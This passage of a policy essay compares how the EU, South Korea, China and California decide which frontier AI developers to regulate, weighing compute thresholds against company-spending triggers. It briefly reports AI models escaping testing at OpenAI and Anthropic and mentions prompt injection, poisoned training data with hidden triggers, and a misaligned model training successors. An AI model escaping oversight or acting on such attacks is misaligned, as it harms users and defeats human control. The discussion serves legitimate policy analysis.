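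The AI Office decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and asked both companies for more information, according to Euronews reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November, it followed up by asking how many incidents had occurred, what effects they had in the EU and what each company had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). By early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies.

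The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not cover what happened. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market fall outside the Act's definition of a general-purpose model. Both of the July disclosures concerned models under test. However, Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives them some support, since it requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's "development", among others. But it applies only to those who already provide a model with systemic risk, so the case could depend on the status of the model that escaped. The guidelines narrow the exclusion a little by treating some internal use as placing a model on the market, for instance where a company's service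 to customers depends on the model. A duty that attached to the company, whatever the status of each model, would avoid much of this argument.

Verification is a second weakness. An open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, which Uuk summarises, points out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. It calls on the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The EU has made some progress on testing. By September 10, its cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. The Commission would also have time to build a case. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit on imposing fines, up to a maximum of ten years.

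### South Korea: computing power and two further conditions

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on January 22, 2026. Article 32 covers AI systems trained with more computing than a threshold the government sets by decree. The company responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

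The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and adds two conditions that must also be met. The system must use the most advanced technology, and its risks must have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. Reaching the South Korean threshold is therefore not enough on its own, whereas a model that reaches the EU threshold is placed in the upper tier unless its provider successfully contests the classification.

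This arrangement exempts harmless large systems without a rebuttal procedure and keeps the number of regulated companies very small. But a system trained with 5×10^25 operations is outside Article 32 however dangerous it proves, because the act has no counterpart to designation by the Commission. The extra conditions also remove some of the certainty that makes a computing threshold attractive, since a company above 10^26 cannot tell from its computing total alone whether it has to report.

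A separate, developer-based trigger applies to foreign firms. A company with no office in South Korea must appoint a local representative if it meets any one of several tests of size:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won in the previous year
- an average of at least one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year

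The representative's tasks include submitting the safety results that Article 32 requires. But the duty to appoint a representative depends on a company's size, while the safety duties depend on computing power, so they can apply to different companies. A large foreign software firm could have to appoint a representative who has no safety results to submit. A small foreign laboratory with a system above 10^26 operations and few Korean users could owe the safety duties but have nobody in Korea for the ministry to pursue. The penalties are light in either case. The act's highest administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

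### China: filing by providers of public services

In China, the duties depend on how AI is used. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 15, 2023, apply to organisations that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Companies and research institutes that develop the technology without offering it to that public are exempt. Under Article 17, a provider whose service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the system. A company whose product only calls a model that has already completed filing can register with a local office through a simpler process.

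The assessment's tests are more specific than anything in the EU Act. In early 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that lists 31 risks, from content that threatens state power to discrimination and breaches of intellectual property. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It draws at least 1,000 at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it ought to answer. The 5% limit prevents a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything.

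China put numerical passing marks into its testing rules, which the EU and the United States avoided doing. It could do so partly because its tests measure something easier than capability evaluations do. Like red-teaming, the tests check a service's answers and not the knowledge behind them.

China's trigger is easy to enforce because regulators can see whether a chatbot is open to the public without knowing anything about its training. The provider must complete the filing before launch, and can't avoid it by distilling a model into a smaller one, because small models need the same filing as large ones. By the end of 2024, the regulator had recorded 302 filed services, whereas the US Commerce Department expected between zero and 15 companies to report under its proposed rule.

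Most of that effort is misdirected if the aim is to reduce catastrophic risk. A shopping assistant built on a small model has to go through the process if it can influence public opinion, while a much more capable model that a company keeps for its own researchers does not. A developer of models like those that broke out of testing at OpenAI and Anthropic would not have to file under the measures until it offered them to the Chinese public.

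## California's vetoed bill and the weakening of computing thresholds, 2024 to 2025

In August 2024, the California legislature passed State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047. It used the 10^26 threshold from President Biden's executive order but attached much heavier duties to it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, partly because he thought a model's size was a poor guide to its danger. OpenAI released models that same month that strengthened his objection.

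### A threshold in operations and dollars

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one trained using more than 10^26 operations, with computing that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. An earlier version, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, covered models trained with 10^26 operations regardless of cost, as well as models that met a second test based on what they could reasonably be expected to do. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, legislators added the minimum cost to answer critics who feared that cheaper computing would bring a growing number of ordinary models under the bill.

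The bill's $100 million cost floor narrowed its coverage from the start. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimated that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, assuming a low rental price for Nvidia's H100 chips. On that estimate, a developer needed about 1.4×10^26 operations to reach $100 million, so the cost floor was stricter than the operation threshold. They also cite evidence that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. If cloud prices fell at that rate, $100 million would buy roughly 3×10^26 operations by late 2026, about as many as a frontier training run uses.

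A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. At Heim and Koessler's prices, that many operations cost about $21 million, so the operation count was the stricter condition here. Unlike the EU's one-third rule, this limit did not rise with the size of the original model. The bill also required the original developer to explain how its tests assessed later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

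From 2027, a state agency would have reset both operation counts every year. The text that passed contains this duty, although Arnold and Bernardo (2025) wrote in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that the final bill provided for no updates except for inflation. But the agency could not have lowered the dollar floors, so if better methods had let a company train a dangerous model for $20 million, reducing the operation count would not have brought that model under the bill.

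Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write and follow a safety protocol that set out how the developer would test for "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or autonomous criminal conduct, or other harm of comparable gravity. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable such harm and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

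From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. They would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30% for later violations. For a $100 million training run, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

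### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and amount of computing or on a system's "actual risks". He wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

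These objections call for different laws. Covering small models would require a broader trigger, while exempting harmless uses would require one that depends on use. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, doubted that the objection about small models was sincere. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, he argued that a bill covering more models would have been even more likely to be vetoed. He may have been right about the politics, but his argument does not show whether small models can be dangerous.

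The second objection is weaker for catastrophic risks. A model that can guide someone through making a pathogen has that ability even if most customers use it to write emails. The bill also took more account of actual risk than the veto message suggests, since its ban on release depended on how dangerous a model was. Its real weakness was that it required no assessment of models below the threshold.

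Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that the state might have to legislate alone. But he wanted any law to rest on evidence. That September he asked three academic and policy leaders to prepare what became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. It called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advised lawmakers to allow for replacing the metric as well as changing the number.

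### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds while conceding that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. Compute most directly predicts a model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text. Their case rests largely on how regulators can use a model's compute figure.

A developer can calculate how much compute a training run will use before it begins, from the model's design and the amount of data. Companies already do this because a large run ties up tens of thousands of chips. A regulator can therefore require strong security during training, when the model can already be stolen.

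Training compute is also easy to measure. An Nvidia A100 chip can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9×10^20 in a week. At that speed, 10,000 chips would need about a year to reach 10^26 operations. The company that runs the data centre can check such figures without seeing the developer's training data or model design.

Heim and Koessler also argue that compute thresholds are hard to evade. With the same methods, using less compute produces a weaker model, whereas a developer could deliberately lower a model's benchmark score without making it much less capable. A training run of 10^26 operations costs about ten times as much as one of 10^25, so a high threshold spares small companies and universities.

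They want compute thresholds to serve only as a first filter. A developer above the threshold would notify the regulator and test its model, and the results would largely determine which safeguards it needed. In the meantime, the developer could take precautions and later drop any that proved unnecessary. They compare this to how the US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before carrying out a full ecological risk assessment.

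On this view, a crude trigger should impose light duties, and heavier duties should require better evidence of danger. SB 1047 only partly followed this principle. Its ban on release depended on a model's risk, but the bill required yearly audits and a shutdown capability for every covered model.

### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI developer Cohere, reached a different conclusion in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), where she called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She pointed out that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a smaller or larger number. Cohere also asked policymakers to consider alternatives in *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer that draws on her essay.

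Much of her evidence concerns small models that beat large ones. On a public leaderboard, the best daily scores for models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. But a model with few parameters can still use a great deal of training compute if it is trained on enough text. Her examples also compare newer models with older ones, so they show how much better data and methods can achieve, but are weaker evidence that compute fails to separate strong models from weak ones built at the same time. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* observes that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute.

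Hooker's argument about prediction is harder to answer. Scaling laws, the statistical relationships between compute and performance, predict a model's loss much more reliably than they predict whether it can do a particular task. Code-writing ability has improved fairly predictably with scale, but other abilities have improved erratically. A government therefore has no scientific basis for expecting models to become able to help with weapons at 10^26 operations rather than at 10^25.

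Heim and Koessler accept much of this. The disagreement is largely about what the trigger has to achieve. Hooker is right that compute alone cannot identify dangerous models. If the trigger only determines who must run tests, including a harmless model costs only some money and paperwork, but a dangerous model below the threshold still escapes the requirement.

Hooker would replace the single number with an index of several measures, including benchmarks for specific risks such as biological weapons. The index would probably track danger better, but the benchmark results would be available only after training, so it could not trigger security duties while a model was being built.

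In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, Dean Ball shared Divyansh Kaushik's worry that thresholds reward companies for using less compute. Companies already had a strong reason to use less, since compute is expensive. Heim and Koessler regard efficiency gains as ordinary progress, not evasion, but the gains make the threshold less accurate either way.

### How reasoning models weakened the proxy

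When governments first adopted compute thresholds, the standard view was that about 99% of a model's training compute went to pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a large collection of documents. Developers then used a little more compute to teach it to follow instructions. An estimate of training compute was therefore almost entirely an estimate of pretraining compute.

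In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a question before answering. The model performed much better than its rivals in mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan report industry estimates that training after pretraining now took 10% to 20% of total compute, with the share expected to grow. A fairly small addition of compute had therefore produced a large gain in ability.

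o1 also improved when it had more computing power to think about each question. Training thresholds leave out this inference compute. Hooker cites an estimate that some earlier techniques for improving a finished model were worth between 5 and 20 times its training compute. At the upper end, a model trained with 5×10^24 operations could match an unimproved one trained with 10^26. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, compared the gain from reasoning to a 100,000-fold improvement in efficiency.

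Heim and Koessler had suggested setting thresholds perhaps ten times lower to allow for future improvements of this kind. They expected these improvements to be gradual and thought a model was unlikely to skip several generations of scaling. A tenfold margin covers part of the 5-to-20 range but would be far too small if Brown's comparison held across many dangerous tasks.

The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that it almost certainly fell outside SB 1047's definition. Within months, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in those subjects. Coding ability matters because it can help with cyberattacks. These models support Newsom's point about size, although they were compact general models from a leading company, not the specialised models he had in mind.

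Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek soon adopted the same approach. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing laws around pretraining just as companies were reportedly becoming disappointed with its returns. He cited an estimate that the world had about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text for training, while leading models already used around 15 trillion. If progress came from other methods, more companies might reach the frontier, and regulators could no longer find them by looking for enormous training runs. The largest runs have kept growing, and developers now combine large-scale training with the newer methods.

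Distillation is one way to make a cheaper model that can fall below a threshold. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, also lists quantisation, which stores a model's parameters less precisely, and pruning, which removes some of its parts. Both can preserve much of the original model's behaviour.

Algorithmic efficiency has a slower but wider effect. As researchers find better designs and training methods, everyone needs fewer operations to reach a given level of ability. If the requirement halved every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would take 2.5×10^25 in 2026. A regulator could lower the threshold to keep up, but the lower threshold would also cover many more start-ups and universities, which is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler describe this as a possible dilemma for regulators, since it is not obvious whether the threshold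 should go up or down.

Arnold and Bernardo still defend the use of compute after these changes. They point out that if two models receive the same inference compute, the one with more training compute tends to perform better. Compute is therefore useful for identifying the likely leaders among models built with similar methods. It is much less useful for deciding whether a model has passed a fixed level of danger, because the compute needed to reach that level keeps falling.

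### What counts as training compute

Reinforcement learning also made total training compute harder to define. Suppose a developer uses 9×10^25 operations for pretraining, and later training makes up 15% of the total. The total is then about 1.06×10^26, just above the US threshold, but pretraining alone is below it. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, because scaling laws are based on it and because many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly. They also noted in 2024 that fine-tuning usually added only about 1%, which is no longer a safe assumption. Under Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, the total also includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation.

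Ball and Ramakrishnan and Hooker identify several cases that a legal definition would have to settle:

- **Synthetic data.** If the operations that produced this material count, the law must also decide how to divide them when several models learn from it.
- **Failed runs.** Besides the work that a developer repeats after a restart, the law must deal with experiments that use a great deal of compute without making the model any better.
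- **Continual learning.** If a model keeps learning while people use it, counting all its operating compute could eventually put even a modest model above the threshold.
- **Combined models.** A "mixture of experts" uses only some of its parts to answer each question. Hooker recommends counting the training of every part. She also asks how to treat a system made of several separate models, each below the threshold.
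- **Automated research.** A covered model might discover a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a powerful model below the threshold. The law could treat the new model as covered because of its origin, but it would be hard to say how much human researchers had contributed.

Arnold and Bernardo reply that developers usually differ so much in their use of compute that they will know which side of the threshold they are on. This is true of most companies, but how compute is counted matters for a company close to the threshold, which also has the strongest reason to choose a favourable method. Different states could also adopt different methods, so the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another. Ball and Ramakrishnan take these difficulties as a reason to base the trigger on the company instead.

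### How many models will pass the thresholds

As of July 2024, Inflection-2 was the only model available in the EU officially reported to have been trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to Heim and Koessler. Outside estimates put a few others, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, above that number. Maldonado notes that Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model to pass 10^26.

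Forecasters expect the number of models above the computing thresholds to rise quickly. Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to Maldonado. Another forecast, which extrapolates from trends in a database of AI models, estimates that by the end of 2028 there will be 45 to 148 models above 10^26 (median 81) and 103 to 306 above 10^25 (median 165), with both ranges being 90% confidence intervals.

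The two forecasts are broadly consistent. If the number of models grew at a constant percentage rate between Epoch's figures, it would reach about 55 in 2028, within the other forecast's range. Epoch counts only models it considers notable, so its total should be somewhat lower. Both forecasts depend on past trends continuing, and an incomplete database may distort those trends.

The evidence from 2026 supports the direction of the forecasts more than their exact numbers. A typical frontier training run now uses about three times the US threshold, so the leading developers' main models are probably above it. But companies often keep their computing totals secret, so a count of models above the threshold in 2026 would still depend largely on outside estimates. The EU's AI Office sent requests to more than 30 providers in August, but that figure can't replace such a count because the lower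 tier of the EU rules covers far smaller models.

A count of models also overstates the number of companies affected. If 25 developers each released eight models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the rules would cover 200 models but only 25 companies. Their burden would depend on whether each new model required a full set of tests or one assessment could cover several similar models.

### A threshold that follows the largest model

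A legislature could prevent this growth by tying the threshold to the largest training run so far. Heim and Koessler describe setting it at a tenth of that run. If the largest run used 3×10^26 operations, the threshold would be 3×10^25. Once a company completed a run of 10^27, the threshold would rise to 10^26 without any new law.

According to the forecast based on database trends, such a rule would cover a median of 14 to 16 models, with a range of 6 to 35, and the median would stay stable in the coming years. A regulator could plan its staffing around that number. Hooker proposes a different relative threshold, which would apply extra scrutiny to the top 5% to 10% of models each year, ranked on her index. She compares it with the EU's poverty-risk threshold, which is 60% of median income and so rises with incomes.

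Under either system, a developer could not work out its duties from its own records. If the threshold were tied to the largest run, the developer would need to know how much compute its biggest rival had used, which the rival may keep secret. The regulator could publish a new threshold each year, but it would need reliable reports from the leading companies to calculate it.

Like the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, a relative threshold can stop covering a model once its rivals improve. In the example above, the rule would cover a model trained with 5×10^25 operations at first and exempt it after the 10^27 run, even if better inference techniques had made it more dangerous. Whether this matters depends on the law's purpose. Toner and Fist distinguish models that push into unknown territory from models above a certain level of risk, and they thought the first group was more practical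 to regulate in 2023, mainly to give the government better information. A moving threshold suits that aim, but it is a poor basis for rules on protecting models from theft, since a model that could help someone make a weapon is still worth stealing after better ones appear.

Arnold and Bernardo suggest a way to let regulators update a definition without giving them unlimited discretion. The law could require any updated definition to cover only models that are the most advanced in at least one field or that substantially increase a specified risk. Under these criteria, a regulator could drop harmless models as the frontier moved on and keep older models covered if they remained dangerous. The law could also set regular review dates and give the responsible agency enough expert staff.

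## The 2025 proposal to regulate the company, and the replies to it

In July 2025, nine months after Newsom's veto, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that lawmakers stop using models as the main trigger for regulation. They argue that a law on frontier AI should apply to a developer based on facts about the company, such as its yearly spending on AI, and that the duties should cover all the company's risky activities, including those that have little to do with any particular model.

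The proposal concerns only the most advanced general-purpose AI, which by its account five to ten US firms develop. It leaves out narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims, and allows for some rules on models and uses alongside the company rule. It does not settle which duties companies should have. The lightest law might only require a company to publish information about its tests and riskiest activities. A stricter law could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for major decisions. Under the strictest, the government could supervise AI companies as closely as nuclear power plants, with operating licences and continuous inspections.

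Ball and Ramakrishnan chose their trigger to suit what they want early regulation to do, which is to produce better information, because experts disagree about which properties make a model dangerous and how to measure them. A trigger that named a dangerous property would require lawmakers to settle the question they were trying to investigate, and could also discourage companies from looking for that property.

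### The billion-dollar clause

The sample clause first defines "covered" research and development as work intended to train advanced models on large and varied data. The express or foreseeable aim must be a model that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks and reason at least about as well as a typical person. The clause then defines the regulated company as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on this work in the previous calendar year or plans to spend more than that in the current one.

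Suppose a company spends $600 million in 2025 and budgets $1.2 billion for 2026. The rule covers it in 2026 because of its plans, before it has spent the money or finished a model. If it cuts its spending to $500 million in 2027, the rule still covers it because of what it spent in 2026, and it drops out in 2028. Counting planned spending lets security duties apply while a model is still in training. This is also the hardest part of the clause to enforce, because a company can revise its internal budget.

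The rule still refers to capability, because its definition of the activity describes what the model is supposed to be able to do. But the definition depends on the developer's aim, so nobody has to test a model to apply it. A company that spent $2 billion only on protein models would probably fall outside the clause, since those models are not meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks.

Ball and Ramakrishnan call the wording illustrative, and legislators could change the sum or count only spending on computing. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a company trigger to need fewer updates than a model trigger because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the models do and is easier for legislators without technical training to follow. A high sum would also spare start-ups and let a small number of expert officials concentrate on a few firms.

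The $1 billion figure has no firmer scientific basis than the threshold of 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often rely on proxies and object mainly to the one lawmakers chose. Spending has some of the same weaknesses, since it too measures what goes into a model. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10^26 operations costs $70 million. At that price, a developer spending $900 million a year could pay for the computing in about a dozen such runs while staying under $1 billion, though it would have almost nothing left for salaries and experiments. As training methods improve, the same budget will buy a more capable model.

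A lower sum would cover that developer, along with many smaller ones. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a Michigan bill, HB 4668, has no compute threshold. It applies to developers that spent at least $100 million over the previous year, provided that at least one model cost them $5 million or more.

### Banks and drugs

US law regulates many banks and insurers as firms, with duties that depend on features such as size, but regulates medicines mainly product by product. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference to how each product becomes dangerous. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of what its maker does later. Drug development is also slow and changes little from year to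 year, so regulators can work with a stable definition of the product.

They think AI developers are more like banks. A company whose system has hundreds of millions of users must keep defending it as attackers find new ways around its safeguards. For example, instructions hidden on a web page might trick an AI agent into revealing a customer's data, or someone might have planted training data that makes the model malfunction when it later receives a certain cue. Even a model with no special ability to cause a catastrophe could do great damage if it failed in thousands of businesses at once. Failures can also spread within an AI company, for instance if a model with the wrong goals helps train its successors or monitors the company's security.

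This comparison works well for models that a company runs on its own servers. It is weaker for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The developer's later conduct has little effect on copies that people already have, so such a model is more like a drug that has left the factory, except that other people can easily modify the model.

US law also does not separate the regulation of firms from that of products as neatly as the analogy suggests. Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that makers of medical devices must register both their establishments and the devices they sell, and that individual securities offerings need registration too. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves acknowledge that financial regulation includes rules for particular products. The analogy therefore supports adding duties for the company more than it supports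 dropping those for the model.

The thresholds also differ in what they measure. A bank's assets give some idea of how much other people could lose if it failed, but a developer's research budget is a poor guide to how many people depend on its models or what a criminal could do with one.

### Risks that do not lie in one model

Ball and Ramakrishnan's best evidence for regulating the company is a set of dangers that a rule about individual models would miss.

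Theft is one of them. A developer might discover a much better training method and guard it poorly, and a hostile government could then steal it and use it to build powerful models. Rules on protecting the developer's models would not cover the method. Lawmakers would also struggle to list dangerous methods in a statute, because a description precise enough to enforce could reveal the method.

The threat may also come from inside the company. A company that fails to vet its staff could hire someone who sabotages the systems it relies on for safety. Its managers could quietly abolish an internal procedure meant to prevent this. Either could happen without any change to the company's models.

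Internal use is a harder problem for rules that attach to models. If a developer uses a powerful model to trade on financial markets, the risk depends on the model, but also on the trading strategy, the staff and the other systems involved. A duty that begins when a company releases a model to customers might never apply.

Several models can also be more dangerous together than separately. Developers already build systems in which many copies of a model work on parts of a task in parallel. A system of a hundred small models might be as dangerous as one large model, even if each is below the compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a company that has both a highly capable autonomous agent without dangerous biological data and a much weaker model with such data. Testing each model alone could miss what the two can do together.

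These examples strongly support company-wide duties, but most of them do not require those duties to be triggered by facts about the company. The EU's Code of Practice already imposes some duties about company management based on a fact about one model.

The exception is a developer that builds a dangerous system entirely from small models, because it would have no covered model to trigger the duties. The largest companies probably all have a model above 10^26, so this gap is most likely to matter for smaller developers, which might also spend less than $1 billion.

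### Avoiding the definition of a "new model"

A law that requires tests or a report for each new model has to define what counts as new. Developers constantly adjust existing models, combine them and connect them to other software. A definition that included every small adjustment would require a report each time, but a narrower one could miss a change that made a model much more dangerous. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that two models derived from the same base often, but not always, behave alike, and that applying the full requirements to both may be redundant. It suggests regulating developers or "model families" instead.

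Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a covered company report regularly on everything it is training, storing or using. The report would disclose any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies, and the tests the company had used to look for them. Between reports, the company would disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capability or the risk of severe harm. This duty would apply whether the company called the result a new model, an update or a new product.

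For example, a company might give an existing model hacking tools and ten times as long to work on each problem, without changing its parameters. A rule for new models might not cover this change, but the proposal would require the company to disclose its decision if the change was likely to make the system substantially more capable.

The 2025 proposal treats model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave, in the same way. Every model available to the public would need an up-to-date specification, but the company could write one for all its models or several for different products.

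This avoids arguments about where one model ends and another begins, but the company must instead judge which changes are "major" and which gains are "substantial". Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that detecting and measuring new capabilities would remain difficult. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft federal statute that Ball wrote later that year, partly revives the question of model boundaries by requiring a company's safety framework to explain how the company decides that a modification is large enough to require new tests. The company may also exclude models that it considers incapable of posing a material catastrophic risk, if it gives its reasons. A regulator would still need some way to check these judgements.

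Laws with a model-based trigger can reduce the problem too. In their comments on the draft California report, Arnold and Bernardo suggest treating similar models as a single model when separate paperwork would be redundant. Rules meant to prevent a particular danger could still apply to modified and distilled versions.

### A model trigger with company-wide duties

Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a hybrid. A law could apply to any developer that has trained at least one model with more than 10^26 operations, or with computing that cost at least $100 million, and regulate the whole company. They think this could be a sensible step towards a trigger based fully on the company. The hybrid would cover insider threats and stolen methods, but it would keep the known faults of compute thresholds.

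If the hybrid also included a spending test, its coverage would depend heavily on whether developers had to meet one test or both. Suppose a start-up trains one model above 10^26 operations on a total budget of $300 million, while a larger company spends $1.5 billion a year on many smaller models. A law that applied to developers with either a large model or $1 billion of spending would cover both companies, whereas a law that required both would cover neither. Requiring both keeps the number of regulated companies low, but it exempts every developer that fails either test.

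California chose the narrower form two months after the paper, but used total revenue instead of AI spending. Most duties under SB 53 apply only to developers that meet both a revenue test and the compute threshold (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

### Splitting a company to stay below the threshold

An obvious way to evade a spending trigger is to divide the research among several companies. Three subsidiaries of one parent could spend $400 million each, or $1.2 billion in total, and each would stay well below the threshold.

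Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that other areas of law already deal with such arrangements. Courts can ignore the legal separation between a company and its owners ("piercing the corporate veil"). Bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies, labour law can treat nominally separate firms as one employer, and banking rules take account of whether companies are under common control. They add that so few companies work at the frontier that a bad-faith attempt would be easy to spot.

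The common-control test is the most useful of these for a reporting duty because a statute can define it in advance, whereas veil-piercing usually depends on a court examining the facts after a dispute has begun. Ball's draft statute adds up all affiliates' spending. It treats one entity as controlling another if it holds at least 25% of the voting interests, can appoint a majority of the governing body or otherwise has a controlling influence. The three subsidiaries would therefore count as one developer. According to Rep. Trahan's office (2026), a House bill of July 2026 also counts affiliates' AI spending, but uses the total to set higher tiers of coverage for developers above the 10^26 threshold.

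The draft also changes the threshold to $1 billion over the preceding 36 months. A company that spent $350 million every year would pass it, although that is far below the yearly figure in the original clause. But the draft no longer counts planned spending. A company that crosses the threshold after the law takes effect must publish its safety framework within 120 days of the spending first appearing in its audited accounts. If it passed $1 billion in February and its accounts for that year came out the following March, the framework would not be due until July, about 17 months after it crossed the threshold. The company could have trained and released a frontier model in that time.

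Independent companies are harder to deal with than subsidiaries. The newsletter post *More on SB 53*, which criticised California's bill shortly before it passed, warns that size thresholds can favour large companies that outsource regulated work to smaller, exempt ones. Ball's draft counts payments for contracted services, so a company that hired others to do its research would have to include the cost. The draft would not cover a company that only licensed a finished model from an independent developer below the threshold.

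Companies would also have some discretion over how much of their spending counts toward the threshold. Only spending "predominantly attributable" to frontier research counts, and many developers use the same chips for research and for serving customers. A company near the threshold would have an incentive to attribute as much of the chips' cost as it could to serving customers. *More on SB 53* adds that thresholds can discourage firms from growing, and cites France's rules for companies with 50 or more employees.

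### The case for keeping the model as the trigger

Three weeks before the Carnegie paper appeared, California's expert working group published a much less favourable view of company thresholds. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Carnegie's president, co-led the working group, and Ball and Ramakrishnan thank him for his comments on their paper.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable". It objects to staff numbers and total revenue as measures, and gives the example of DeepSeek, a small company whose models became highly influential. A trigger based on AI spending would exclude a bank with $50 billion in revenue that spent $50 million on AI, and include a laboratory with a few hundred staff that spent $3 billion. But it would miss a small developer that built a leading model cheaply.

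The working group also found development costs hard to compare between companies. It was discussing the cost of models, but yearly budgets have the same problem. Developers could report very different sums for similar research, depending on whether they own or rent their chips and how much they pay their staff.

Its general advice was to match the threshold to the rule's purpose. A law meant to spare start-ups might use company size, for example, while a law against misuse might use the results of capability tests. By this standard, AI spending suits Ball and Ramakrishnan's aim of learning about the frontier, since the companies that spend the most are likely to encounter many new capabilities first. It is a poor fit for a law meant to find every model that could help someone make a weapon. Ball's own draft uses spending to decide who needs a safety framework, but requires a model specification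 from developers with at least 25 million monthly US users if minors might foreseeably use their products.

In April 2025, three months before the Carnegie paper, Arnold and Bernardo of the Institute for Law & AI agreed with the working group that compute thresholds, combined with other measures, were "at present" preferable to developer-level ones. They wrote for themselves, not for the institute. Their reasoning still conflicts with the Carnegie paper's spending trigger, because they think the special problems of foundation models come from the models themselves and not from their creators, who vary considerably.

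They would use compute to decide which models to examine, and capability tests to decide which of those needed further attention. Smaller developers could still have lighter duties, such as reporting without running the same evaluations as large ones. A regulator could also exempt a model that had been in use for months without contributing materially to a risk.

Much of the disagreement depends on which danger a law is meant to address. If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, a stolen copy is just as useful to the thief whether its developer spent $100 million or $10 billion. Arnold and Bernardo's approach fits that case better. If the danger is sabotage by an employee or careless internal use, the risk depends much more on how the company is run, so Ball and Ramakrishnan have the stronger argument.

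### Dangerous models from smaller developers

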